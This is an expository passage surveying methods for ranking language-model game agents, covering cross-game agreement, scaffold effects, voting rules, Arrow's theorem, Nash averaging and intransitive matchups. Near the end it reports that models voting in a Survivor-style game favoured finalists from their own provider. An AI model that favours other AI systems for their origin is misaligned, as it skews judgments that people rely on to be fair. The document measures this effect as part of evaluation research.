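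The 12 agents combined nine models with four scaffolds and played 480 three-player matches, 48 in each game. An agent's score is the share of opponents that finished behind it. For each game, Zhang and colleagues ranked the agents by their average score in the other nine games and compared that ranking with the one from the game itself. The mean tau was 0.664, and 83.9% of agent pairs were in the same order in both rankings. Agreement was lowest for Splendor (0.49) and highest for Carcassonne (0.86).

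This figure and the 0.956 for the card games measure different things. The 0.956 comes from comparing two rankings that share 49 games, while Zhang and colleagues compare a ranking with a game that was not used to produce it. The nearest equivalent is to compare the 50-game card ranking with each of the six new games. In that comparison, 81% of pairs are in the same order and the mean tau is 0.62, which agrees closely with Zhang and colleagues' result.

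Luck accounts for part of the disagreement among the board games. Zhang and colleagues randomly split each game's 48 matches into two halves and compared the rankings from each half. The mean tau was 0.47, and for Splendor it was 0.18. When a game's halves agree so little, its low agreement with other games is almost no evidence that it requires different skills. Ark Nova is the clearest exception. Its halves agree at 0.69, more than its full ranking agrees with those of the other nine games (0.60), so its ranking probably differs for reasons other than luck.

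As in the card games, the agents that change places are mostly of similar strength. The two best agents both run GPT-5.6-Sol, one with OpenAI's scaffold Codex and the other with OpenCode. On average, they finished ahead of 75.4% and 75.6% of their opponents, respectively. The Codex version scored higher than the OpenCode version in four games, scored lower in five, and tied in one. The weakest agent, which scored 16.0%, was behind both in every game.

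An average can still hide large differences between games. GPT-5.6-Terra with Codex had an average score of 50.2%, but under Elo-scale ratings it came second in Brass: Birmingham, a game of industry and trade, and eleventh in Azul, a tile-laying game. A conventional search program varied even more, finishing ahead of 83% of its opponents in Brass and none in Wingspan, although it played only six matches of each. The ranking is therefore fairly stable for language-model agents, but may not be for agents built in other ways.

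### When the scaffold changes

Which scaffold did better also depended on the board game. Qwen3.8-Max scored 70.2% on average with Alibaba's scaffold Qwen Code and 58.3% with OpenCode, though the computing for Qwen Code cost about three times as much at list prices ($48 per match against $15). Qwen Code was 42 percentage points ahead in The Castles of Burgundy but 33 points behind in Ark Nova.

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen Code's advantage averaged 30 points in the four games that combine spatial planning with open information, and zero in the other six. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups of games runs from 12 to 47 points. But they seem to have defined the groups after seeing where the agent did well, which makes a pattern like this easier to find.

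In the main tournament, the two versions also met different opponents, so Zhang and colleagues ran smaller studies that kept opponents, seats and starting positions the same. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max went from 33% with OpenCode to 92% with Qwen Code and did better in all six starting positions. The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash gained only 8 percentage points from the same change.

In another of these studies, the order of two models may depend on the scaffold. Across Splendor and 7 Wonders, DeepSeek V4 Flash led Qwen3.8-Flash by 58% to 33% when both used OpenCode, but Qwen3.8-Flash led by 64% to 58% when both used Qwen Code. The interval for the difference between the models' gains from switching scaffolds includes zero, so 72 matches are too few to establish this reversal. On coding tasks, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) could predict an agent's success by adding separate contributions from its model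 and its scaffold. The Splendor result suggests that this may not always work in games, but six starting positions are weak evidence.

### Why other tests find larger changes

These findings fit the larger reversals in Kaggle Game Arena, which compared only leading models and so had no very weak agents to keep the overall ranking stable. Leaving Llama out of the table of six new games lowers the minimum agreement with the 50-game ranking from 0.66 to 0.53. But close performance does not explain every reversal. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were clearly separated in both chess and poker, but in opposite orders, so the two games must require different skills.

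The similarity of the games matters too. The Eurogames share a basic design, and the 50 card games come from one generator. The study by He and colleagues included games as different as Werewolf and Rock-Paper-Scissors, and only the rankings from its two families of games about alliances and persuasion agreed closely. The card-game study gives mixed evidence. Its ranking carried over less well to ten generated card games without betting (0.83) than to ten new betting games (0.96), but it carried over almost perfectly to the six very different games once their results were pooled.

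### Choosing the next game

If some games are more informative about the ranking than others, an evaluator could run fewer matches by choosing games as the results come in. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) calls this active evaluation. In each round, a method picks a task and two agents, receives both agents' scores and updates its ranking. The aim is to get close to the true ranking in as few rounds as possible.

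To measure the error, Lanctot and colleagues combine two mistakes: missing some of the true top k agents, and putting those k agents in the wrong order. With m agents,

error = w × (share of the top k missed) + (1 − w) × (share of their pairs in the wrong order)

where w = (m − k)/(m − 1). With eight agents and k at 3, the first mistake gets 71% of the weight. Averaging this error over all rounds rewards methods that find a good ranking early.

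Lanctot and colleagues first used artificial data, with eight agents and 50 tasks, because measuring a ranking's error requires knowing the true order. Each task had its own ranking, drawn at random around the true one. One method selects a small set of tasks that represents the different rankings in proportion to how common they are, and updates the set as results come in. When the tasks mostly agreed, choosing tasks at random and averaging the scores worked best, with an average error of 0.003 for the top three agents, against 0.009 for the selection method. When the tasks disagreed more, the selection method did best, with an error of 0.037 against 0.049 for random choice with averaging.

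The results were less encouraging on real data. Lanctot and colleagues used published averages and spreads to simulate results for eight players on 57 Atari video games. Most of the players were programs trained by trial and error, and none was a language model. Since the true order of the players was unknown, they used the order that agreed best with the 57 games in its place. The method that chose representative tasks came eleventh of 16 methods on the top three players, with an error of 0.045, compared with 0.019 for the best method. The best method picked its games at random, so its advantage came from how it combined the results. Only a few of the methods adapted their choice of tasks, so this is an early test of the idea.

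For language-model agents, active evaluation would probably help most with varied collections such as the one He and colleagues used, and less with the generated card games, where 12 random games already recover most of the order. An evaluator could also choose hard games, where the gaps are wider. In the eight hardest card games, the gap between the best and worst models is 1.7 times as wide as in all 50, or 1.35 times after adjusting for the size of the stakes. But a ranking based on hard games may differ from the ranking over all 50. Claude Fable 5.1 ties for fifth over all 50 games and comes fourth in the eight hardest, although its rating is too uncertain to show that the difference is real.

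## Combining results from different games

Claude Fable 5.1 came first in one of the six additional games in the card-game study, eighth in another, and fifth when the results from all six were averaged. Other ways of combining the results can rank the same agents differently. Playing more episodes would not show which ranking is right, because that depends on how much each game should count.

### Weights and scales

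Suppose agent A scores 0.8 in one game and 0.4 in another, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the first game has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are

A: 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w

B: 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w

Agent A leads agent B only if the first game's weight is greater than 0.4. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55, but equal weighting is also a choice. If the evaluator adds a third game much like the second and counts all three equally, the first game's weight falls to a third and B wins. The evaluator cannot determine the right weights from the scores. Someone choosing an agent to negotiate contracts would reasonably give bargaining games more weight than chess.

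Different units make the problem worse. For example, Kaggle Game Arena measures chess in rating points and poker in big blinds. If the second game above were scored from 0 to 100, B would have 60 points to A's 40, and the first game would barely affect the sum of the raw scores.

Evaluators therefore normalize scores to put them on a common scale. One common method gives the worst agent in each game 0 and the best agent 1, and places the others proportionally in between. But this also sets the weights of the games, which the evaluator has not chosen. Dividing by the range makes a small lead count for more in a game where the agents' scores are close together. In the example, dividing by the ranges, 0.3 and 0.2, has the same effect as setting w to 0.4, so A and B tie.

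The weights then depend on which other agents are playing, so a third agent, C, can change whether A or B leads even if C comes last in both games. If C scores 0.1 and 0.3, the ranges become 0.7 and 0.3, w falls to 0.30 and B leads. If C scores 0.4 and 0.1 instead, w rises to 0.56 and A leads.

A one-point gain may not represent the same progress in every game, even when all the games use the same scale. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that improvement may come more easily in one task than in another. An average then rewards progress on the easier task more.

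### Games as voters

An evaluator can avoid normalizing scores by using only the order of the agents in each game. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) introduces an approach called Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each game as a voter that ranks the agents and combines the rankings using voting rules.

Elections have problems of their own, which three games are enough to show:

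| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | A | B | C |
| Game 2 | B | C | A |
| Game 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A finishes ahead of agent B in two of the three games, B ahead of C in two, and C ahead of A in two. Each game produces a clear ranking, but the majority comparisons between pairs of agents form a cycle. The French philosopher Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

The Borda count always produces a ranking. In each game, it gives an agent one point for every agent that finishes below it. Here all three agents get 3 points, but dropping any one game breaks the tie:

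| Dropped game | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Game 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Game 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | B |

An evaluator who wanted a particular agent to win would only have to drop the game in which it came last.

Cycles also occur in real benchmarks. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for them in language models' results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They used measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, as the voters instead of games. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two measures out of three. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

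Searching deliberately for cycles makes them look more common than they are. When Gordienko and colleagues tested 83 groups of models with 42 combinations of measures, majority comparisons gave a consistent order, without cycles, in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles are therefore probably rare among similar card games and more likely in a mix of chess, Werewolf and bargaining.

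### Four voting rules

Voting rules differ in how they handle cycles. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, which can equally be nine games. Four of them rank the agents A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A finishes ahead of B by 6 games to 3, B ahead of C by 7 to 2, and C ahead of A by 5 to 4. Four rules used in Voting-as-Evaluation give these results:

- Borda adds up the points from all nine games. A and B tie with 10 points, and C has 7.
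- Copeland gives an agent one point for each rival that it beats in more games than it loses, and half a point for a tie. Each agent beats one rival, so all three tie.
- Ranked Pairs lists the pairwise wins from the largest margin to the smallest, and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts B over C and A over B, and rejects C over A. The order is A, B, C.
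- Iterative Maximal Lotteries gives each agent a probability, such that an agent drawn at random wins at least as many games as it loses, on average, against any rival. Agents with a probability above zero form the top level. The rule then removes them and repeats the process with the rest. Here the probabilities are 5/9 for A, 3/9 for C and 1/9 for B, so all three share a level, in the order A, C, B.

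With these probabilities, the average margin against each agent is zero. Against B, for example, A wins by 3 games and C loses by 5, so the average is 5/9 × 3 − 3/9 × 5 = 0.

The choice of rule can change the winner even without a cycle. These are the ranks of the eight models that played all three games in Kaggle Game Arena, renumbered to leave out the other models, with the points that two of the rules give them:

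| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro beats each of the other models in at least two games out of three, so Copeland, Ranked Pairs and Iterative Maximal Lotteries all put it first. Borda puts GPT-5.2 first because GPT-5.2 never finishes below third, while Gemini 3 Pro loses many points by coming sixth in poker. More matches would not settle whether a good all-rounder should rank above a model that wins most games but does badly in one, because that is a value judgment.

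### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy five reasonable conditions at once. The theorem holds whenever there are at least three agents and at least two games. In terms of games, the conditions are:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles, although it may contain ties.
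- Weak Pareto: if every game ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each game orders A and B, and not on any other agent.
- Non-dictatorship: no single game decides the order of every pair it separates, regardless of the other games.

Majority comparisons satisfy independence, but they violate social ordering when they form a cycle. Borda always gives a ranking but violates independence, as the Game Arena results show. GPT-5.2 ranks first overall and finishes ahead of both Claude models in all three games. Yet if the evaluator removes the Claude models, Gemini 3 Pro moves into first place with 12 Borda points to GPT-5.2's 11.

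This matters for any leaderboard that ranks by average win rate, which Gordienko and colleagues note gives the same order as Borda. In their results for high-school world history, Claude-3-Opus was third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude-3-Opus down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found this kind of change in 44 of the 57 subjects.

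The theorem shows that no rule works for every possible combination of rankings, but a real benchmark produces only some of these combinations, so it may not have this problem. The Game Arena results contain no cycle, for example, so majority comparisons give a consistent ranking there. Majority comparisons also give a consistent ranking whenever the number of voters is odd and the rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the agents can be arranged in a line, such as from small to large, so that on each side of a voter's top choice, agents farther away rank lower.

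The theorem also does not apply directly to benchmarks that use numerical scores, because it covers only rules that use rankings alone. Averaging raw scores always gives a ranking, and the order of A and B does not depend on C, but this method assumes that a point is worth the same in every game. Normalizing by the range makes that order depend on C again, as in the two-game example.

### Returning probabilities

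Maximal lotteries, the method that Iterative Maximal Lotteries repeats at each level, avoid some of these conflicts by returning probabilities instead of a ranking. Lanctot and colleagues favor them for three properties. First, an agent that beats every other agent gets a probability of 1. Second, adding near-copies of an agent does not change the result for the others. Third, if two separate sets of games produce the same winner, combining the sets does not change it. No rule that returns a definite winner can have both the first and third properties.

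However, the probabilities can be very sensitive to the weights. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three chatbots and two groups of voters. In both groups, chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2 and chatbot 2 beats chatbot 3. Chatbot 1 also beats chatbot 3 among English speakers, but loses to it among Spanish speakers. Every win is by 80% to 20%. If English speakers have 51% of the weight, chatbot 1 gets a probability of 1. If they have 49%, chatbots 1 and 3 each get just under one half.

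Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which chooses the probabilities that give the best result in the least favorable group. On votes from LMArena, divided into four groups by language, the ordinary lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models. The same method could treat types of games as the groups, and would then identify a set of agents that cover one another's weaknesses. Such a set is more useful to someone who can deploy several agents than to someone who needs one.

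### Ranking language models again

To test how much the voting rule matters, Lanctot and colleagues applied eight rules to published results from AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents. The tasks include a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, database work and online shopping. AgentBench's own ranking divides each score by the average score on that task, so a point on a hard task counts for more.

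GPT-4 had the best score on seven of the eight tasks and came first among the 25 models under every rule. The middle of the table was less stable. ChatGLM2 was eighth by AgentBench's own score, fifth under Borda and seventh under Copeland. With only eight tasks, one or two close results could explain these changes.

The rankings differed much more from rule to rule in results from 54 Atari video games. The ten players were eight trained programs, a human, and a program that moved at random. Under plurality, which counts only first places, the human came first, with the best score in 19 games. Under Copeland, the human came seventh, because the better programs beat the human in most games. A program called Rainbow had the best score in only 11 games but beat every other player in head-to-head comparisons.

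### Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions

Another approach, the Kemeny–Young rule, chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Suppose two games rank three agents A, B, C and three games rank them C, A, B. The five games give 15 pairwise results. The order C, A, B contradicts four of them and every other order contradicts at least five, so the rule ranks C first. Checking every order soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, since ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

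Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace this search with ratings. Each time a game puts agent a above agent b, the method adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((R_a − R_b)/t))

where R_a and R_b are the agents' ratings and t is a constant. The penalty is close to 0 if a has a much higher rating than b, one half if the ratings are equal, and close to 1 if b has a much higher rating. The total is therefore a smoothed count of contradictions, and a computer adjusts the ratings step by step to reduce it.

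In the five-game example, Elo ratings put A first, because A wins 7 of its 10 pairwise comparisons and C wins 6. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first, because C beats both rivals by three games to two. Lanctot and colleagues prove that an agent that beats every rival in this way gets the highest possible rating when the total penalty is at its minimum. The step-by-step search does not always reach the minimum, but in data from real elections and sports with up to 500 candidates, it put such a winner first in at least 92% of cases.

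Soft Condorcet Optimization is most useful when many pairs of agents have never played each other, as happens in arenas. In simulated tournaments with 20 agents and four players per match, it came closest to the true ranking whenever at least 59% of the pairs had not met. It also did slightly better than Elo at predicting results in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, using data from 31,049 games between people on a website. Elo and Copeland each put an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players per game in the wrong order, compared with 8.10 for Soft Condorcet Optimization and 8.05 for a variant of it. The share of correctly ordered pairs therefore rose from 60% to about 62% at best. Even this small gain may be overstated, because 8.10 and 8.05 are the lowest errors on the test games during fitting, and the errors rose again afterward.

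### Variety makes rankings less stable

The weights given to games affect the overall ranking only when the games rank the agents differently. Changing the weights should therefore alter the ranking more easily in a benchmark with more varied games. Zhang and Hardt measured how strong this effect is in 18 benchmarks, of which seven average scores and eleven rank by win rate. None of these benchmarks consists of games between agents, but the same reasoning applies.

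Their measure of diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically and 1 when the rankings are unrelated. They measure sensitivity as the largest shift in the final ranking that they could produce with changes that should not matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average.

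Diversity and the share of model pairs that could change order had a correlation of 0.96. In OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82, 54% of model pairs could change order, compared with 12% in SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13. For benchmarks that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt started with the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most disrupt their order. The correlation for these benchmarks was 0.61, and in more than half of them, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. The comparison also included two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, and these extremes probably strengthen the correlations.

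These are worst cases, because the search could reduce a task's influence to 1% of its original level, which no evaluator would do by accident. A more ordinary change can have little effect, even in a varied benchmark. When He and colleagues gave their five families of games equal weight, the overall ranking hardly changed.

### The case for keeping the margins

Voting rules ignore the size of a lead. In the two-game example, A leads by 0.3 in one game and B by 0.2 in the other, but every rule that treats the games equally gives a tie. In Game Arena's poker, GPT-5.2 finished 62 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A voting rule would treat a lead of one big blind per 100 hands the same way, as long as the order of the models did not change. Even a tiny lead due to luck counts as a full win. In their 2023 study, Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that Voting-as-Evaluation discards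 scores that may contain useful information.

Defenders of voting rules reply that margins from different games are rarely comparable, and that a few games with unusual scores can dominate an average. Lanctot and colleagues provide some evidence for this in their study of active evaluation. Averaging was among the best methods on artificial data, where all tasks used the same scale. On the Atari games, it was the worst of 16 methods at ranking the top three players, with an error of 0.242, even though they had normalized each game's scores by the range. Soft Condorcet Optimization was the best, with an error of 0.019.

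However, the Atari test favored methods that ignore margins. It used the ranking that contradicted the fewest pairwise results as a stand-in for the true order, which is almost exactly what Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for. An average that correctly gave more credit for large leads would have counted as wrong wherever it differed from that ranking.

The best choice therefore depends on whether the games share a meaningful unit. Averaging makes sense for the 50 generated card games because they all pay out in chips. Ranks are safer for combining a chess rating with a poker profit, which have no common unit. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* raises a further objection that applies to both averages and votes.

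According to a 2026 paper, a single overall ranking can hide how agents' strengths differ between contexts. Publishing each game's results next to the combined ranking would let readers see those differences and choose their own weights for the games.

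## How the other players affect a rating

A model's ranking within a single game can depend on who else is playing. He et al. found that when GPT-5-mini ran the werewolves in Werewolf and other models ran the villagers, the werewolves won 89% of the time. When GPT-5-mini ran both sides, the werewolves won only 37% of the time, probably because GPT-5-mini is also an unusually good villager. That was the lowest figure for any of the ten models, so a test in which each model played only against itself would rank GPT-5-mini last as a werewolf.

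A win rate depends on both agents in a match, or on all of them in games with more than two players. Ratings are meant to correct for this by giving more credit for beating strong opponents. The correction works only if an agent that is strong against one opponent is about equally strong against the others.

### What a rating leaves out

Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and a rating system summarizes all 190 results in 20 numbers. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, work out what this summary loses. They convert each win probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An even match has log-odds of 0, and a 99% chance of winning has log-odds of 4.6. The log-odds that agent i beats agent j then split into two parts:

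log-odds = (r_i − r_j) + c_ij

Here r_i is agent i's average log-odds against the whole pool, which is essentially an Elo rating on another scale. The matchup term c_ij is how much better i does against j than their ratings predict. If every matchup term is zero, an agent gets the same rating whichever opponents it meets. Otherwise its rating may depend on its opponents, because its matchup terms sum to zero over the whole pool but may not over part of the pool or after new agents join.

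Large matchup terms can make results intransitive, meaning that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. These cycles arise within one game, whereas those in the previous section arose because different games ranked the agents differently. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one version of the Go program AlphaGo beat another version 70% of the time, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

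One remedy is to give each agent two more numbers, x and y, and predict

log-odds = r_i − r_j + x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j

If three agents' (x, y) values are evenly spaced around a circle, the added terms can favor A over B, B over C and C over A. This version correctly predicted the winner in all three Go pairings. A closer fit is unsurprising because this version uses three numbers per program instead of one. The better fit also doesn't show which program is best.

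### How a copy changes the winner

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each agent wins one match out of two, so all three are equal. Then someone enters an exact copy of C, which ties with the original:

| | vs. A | vs. B | vs. C | vs. copy of C | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | ½ | 1.5 |
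| Copy of C | 1 | 0 | ½ | – | 1.5 |

B now leads and A is last, although no agent has changed how it plays. A Bradley–Terry fit to these results rates B about 183 points above A and predicts that B will score 74% against A, even though A beats B every time.

Developers often release several versions of a model, so near-copies are common in the pool, though exact copies are rare. An agent that does well against one developer's models gains from each new version that joins the pool. A developer could also deliberately raise its agent's rating by entering many copies of another agent that its own agent beats.

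### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, a rating method whose results don't change when copies of an agent are added. It replaces the equal weighting of opponents with weights from an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

The first step is to write down the log-odds for every pair. A guaranteed win would have infinite log-odds, so we assume each win in the cycle has a probability of 99%, or log-odds of 4.6.

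In a second, hypothetical game, two people each secretly pick an agent. Each person's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other's. Always picking A would be a mistake, because the other person could pick C. The only safe plan is to pick A, B and C with probability one third each. Against this plan, every pick has an average payoff of zero. Picking C more often, for example, would let the other person gain by picking B.

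An agent's rating is its average log-odds against its opponents, weighted by these probabilities. Without the copy, all three agents have a rating of 0.

When the copy joins, it can do nothing that C could not already do, so the safe plan still picks one of the two a third of the time. Any split of that third between them works equally well. The method takes the most even split, which gives each of them one sixth. A's rating is then

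1/3 × 4.6 − 1/6 × 4.6 − 1/6 × 4.6 = 0

The two ways of averaging compare as follows. The equal weights include each agent's even match with itself.

| | Rating with equal weights | Nash weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Two hundred copies would also make no difference, because they would share the same third. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, the voting method described earlier, and that it extends them from majority votes to any zero-sum payoffs.

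### Equilibrium ratings with three players

On leaderboards such as LMArena, a result depends on three choices, namely two models and a user's prompt. Users can submit similar prompts many times. *Deviation Ratings* notes that an earlier extension of Nash averaging to games with more than two players did not guarantee that copies would leave the ratings unchanged.

*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats such an evaluation as a game with three players. The king and the rebel each choose a model, the prompt player chooses a prompt, and a judge compares the two models' answers. The king and the rebel each score more when the judge prefers their own model, but the rebel incurs a penalty for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores more when the judge clearly prefers one answer over the other, so it looks for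 prompts that separate the chosen models. A model's rating is how much the king's average score at equilibrium would change if the king always chose that model.

A game like this can have many equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and the definition favors neither. Liu and colleagues therefore need a rule for selecting one, but an ordinary rule would let copies affect the result again. If a player has two options, A and B, and someone adds nine copies of B, a rule that starts from equal probabilities gives B and its copies ten elevenths of the total. Liu and colleagues' rule measures how similar the options' payoffs are and treats identical options as one, so A keeps one half.

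Liu and colleagues tested the method on 17 models' answers to 500 prompts. At first, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. They then added copies of prompts on which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. The model fell well down the Elo ranking after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, which makes its first place doubtful, but the comparison between the two methods is still fair because both used the same judgments.

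The same design could work for a set of games, with the third player choosing a game instead of a prompt. Ten nearly identical card games would then affect the ratings little more than one would.

### Objections to equilibrium methods

Within one game, win probabilities provide a common scale for comparing opponents. Results from several games need normalizing first, which raises the problems described earlier. When Balduzzi and colleagues compared 20 players on 54 Atari games, they first rescaled each game's scores from 0 to 1. Under Nash averaging, the human player tied for first with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than people on average because the collection had too many games that suited programs.

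Lanctot and colleagues object that agents' ratings at the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks, even when results from many are available. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a small subset of prompts strongly influenced their ratings. Lanctot and colleagues also point out that evaluators cannot give an important task extra weight by repeating it, since the method ignores copies. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

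Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ranking, but adding a new agent can. Suppose D joins the three agents in the cycle and beats A 60% of the time, B 70% and C 80%. D then gets all the weight, so the other three are ranked only by their results against D, which puts A first, B second and C third. That is reasonable for an agent that will face the strongest opponents available, but less so for one that will mostly face ordinary ones.

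A small change in results can also cause a large change in ratings. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C beats A just over half the time. All three agents then rate 0. If A instead beats C just over half the time, A gets all the weight in the Nash average and B's rating drops to about −1.5, even though B's results have not changed. With a few hundred matches per pair, luck alone could cause this drop, so a Nash average is more useful as a check on an ordinary rating than as a replacement for it.

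### Loops in board games

How much this matters depends on how large the matchup terms are in practice. *Who is a Better Player* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which 20 language-model players competed in chess, Gomoku, Reversi, Tic-Tac-Toe and a game whose rules the two players negotiated first. The paper counts loops, in which each player beat the next and the last beat the first. Chess averaged 8 loops per round of the tournament, Reversi and Tic-Tac-Toe averaged 79 each, and Gomoku and the negotiated game averaged 93 each. Some loops included as many as 19 of the 20 players.

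These loops are weak evidence of real intransitivity, because each pair met only once per round. If coin flips decided every match, a quarter of all groups of three players would form a loop on average, or 285 of the 1,140. Chess may have few loops because its results depend less on luck, but it could also be because draws add no arrow. Zhou and colleagues describe the loops as a sign of unstable play.

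### Better evidence from Exploding Kittens

Much larger samples are available for Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing a particular card without the right defense. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained neural networks to play the two-player version and had 50 of them play one another, with 500 games per pair. These agents are not language models, but the tournament is large enough to separate the effects of particular matchups from luck.

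Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all groups of three form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In 26 of the 190 pairs among these agents, the lower-rated agent beat the higher-rated one, with a 95% interval that excluded an even match. Chance alone should produce at most about five such results, so in most of these pairs the lower-rated agent's advantage is probably real.

The other players also affect which agent comes first. One agent won 58.5% of its games, the highest share of any of the 50 agents, and so came first in a Bradley–Terry ranking. But it came eighth when Ananda Kumar counted all the games between two agents as one match, because it beat only 38 of its 49 opponents. Its win rate ranged from 37% to 76% depending on the opponent. The agent that came first by matches won 57.0% of its games but beat 47 opponents. Of the 50 agents, 23 moved two or more places between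 the two rankings. Grok 4's third place in Game Arena's poker is a similar case.

Success against the other trained agents did not predict success against language models. The top 20 agents each played 200 games against Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and 200 against Google's Gemma-4-31B, and won between 82.5% and 92.8% of them. An agent's rank against the language models had a correlation of −0.12 with its rank by matches and −0.28 with its Bradley–Terry rank.

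With 20 agents, neither correlation differs clearly from zero. Both would probably have been higher if weaker agents had taken part, because the top 20 were close in strength. When they played a further 2,000 games per pair, the best agent won only 54.5% of its games. Still, the three agents that did best against the language models finished 16th, 17th and last among the 20.

Those three agents came from a training method that reserved at least 40% of practice games for fixed outside opponents, instead of having the agent mostly play earlier versions of itself. They also had the best results against a simple rule-based program and a player that moved at random. Ananda Kumar suggests that practicing against varied opponents prepares an agent for unfamiliar play but makes it somewhat weaker against agents like itself. This is plausible, but each training method used only one starting seed,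 and no experiment varied the 40% figure in steps.

### When the other players vote

In some games, the other players choose the winner directly. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games modeled on the television show *Survivor*, using 49 language models. Each game starts with seven models, which talk in private, make speeches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain.

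Murphy rated the models with a version of the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger groups. Each model has a skill, and its chance of winning a game is its skill divided by the total skill of all the players in that game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. The method assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever else is playing. The 999 games are too few to test this for every combination, since 49 models can form about 86 million groups of seven.

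The final votes show that the assumption is not quite right. Voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely than voters from other providers to support a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). This comparison accounts for some providers' models being more popular with everyone. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, while for Anthropic's it was 3.7 points and could be due to chance. The players had anonymous names, so models may have favored finalists that argued the way they do, without knowing who made them.

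This preference is large enough to affect close rankings. If the other four voters are equally likely to choose either finalist, one voter with the average preference raises the favored finalist's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. With the preference measured for OpenAI models, the chance rises to 56%. The ratings imply that GPT-5.4, in fourth place, has about a 55% chance of beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in fifth. Adding more OpenAI models to the pool could therefore widen that gap without any change in how well either model plays. The preference cannot explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both are OpenAI models.

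### When opponents matter

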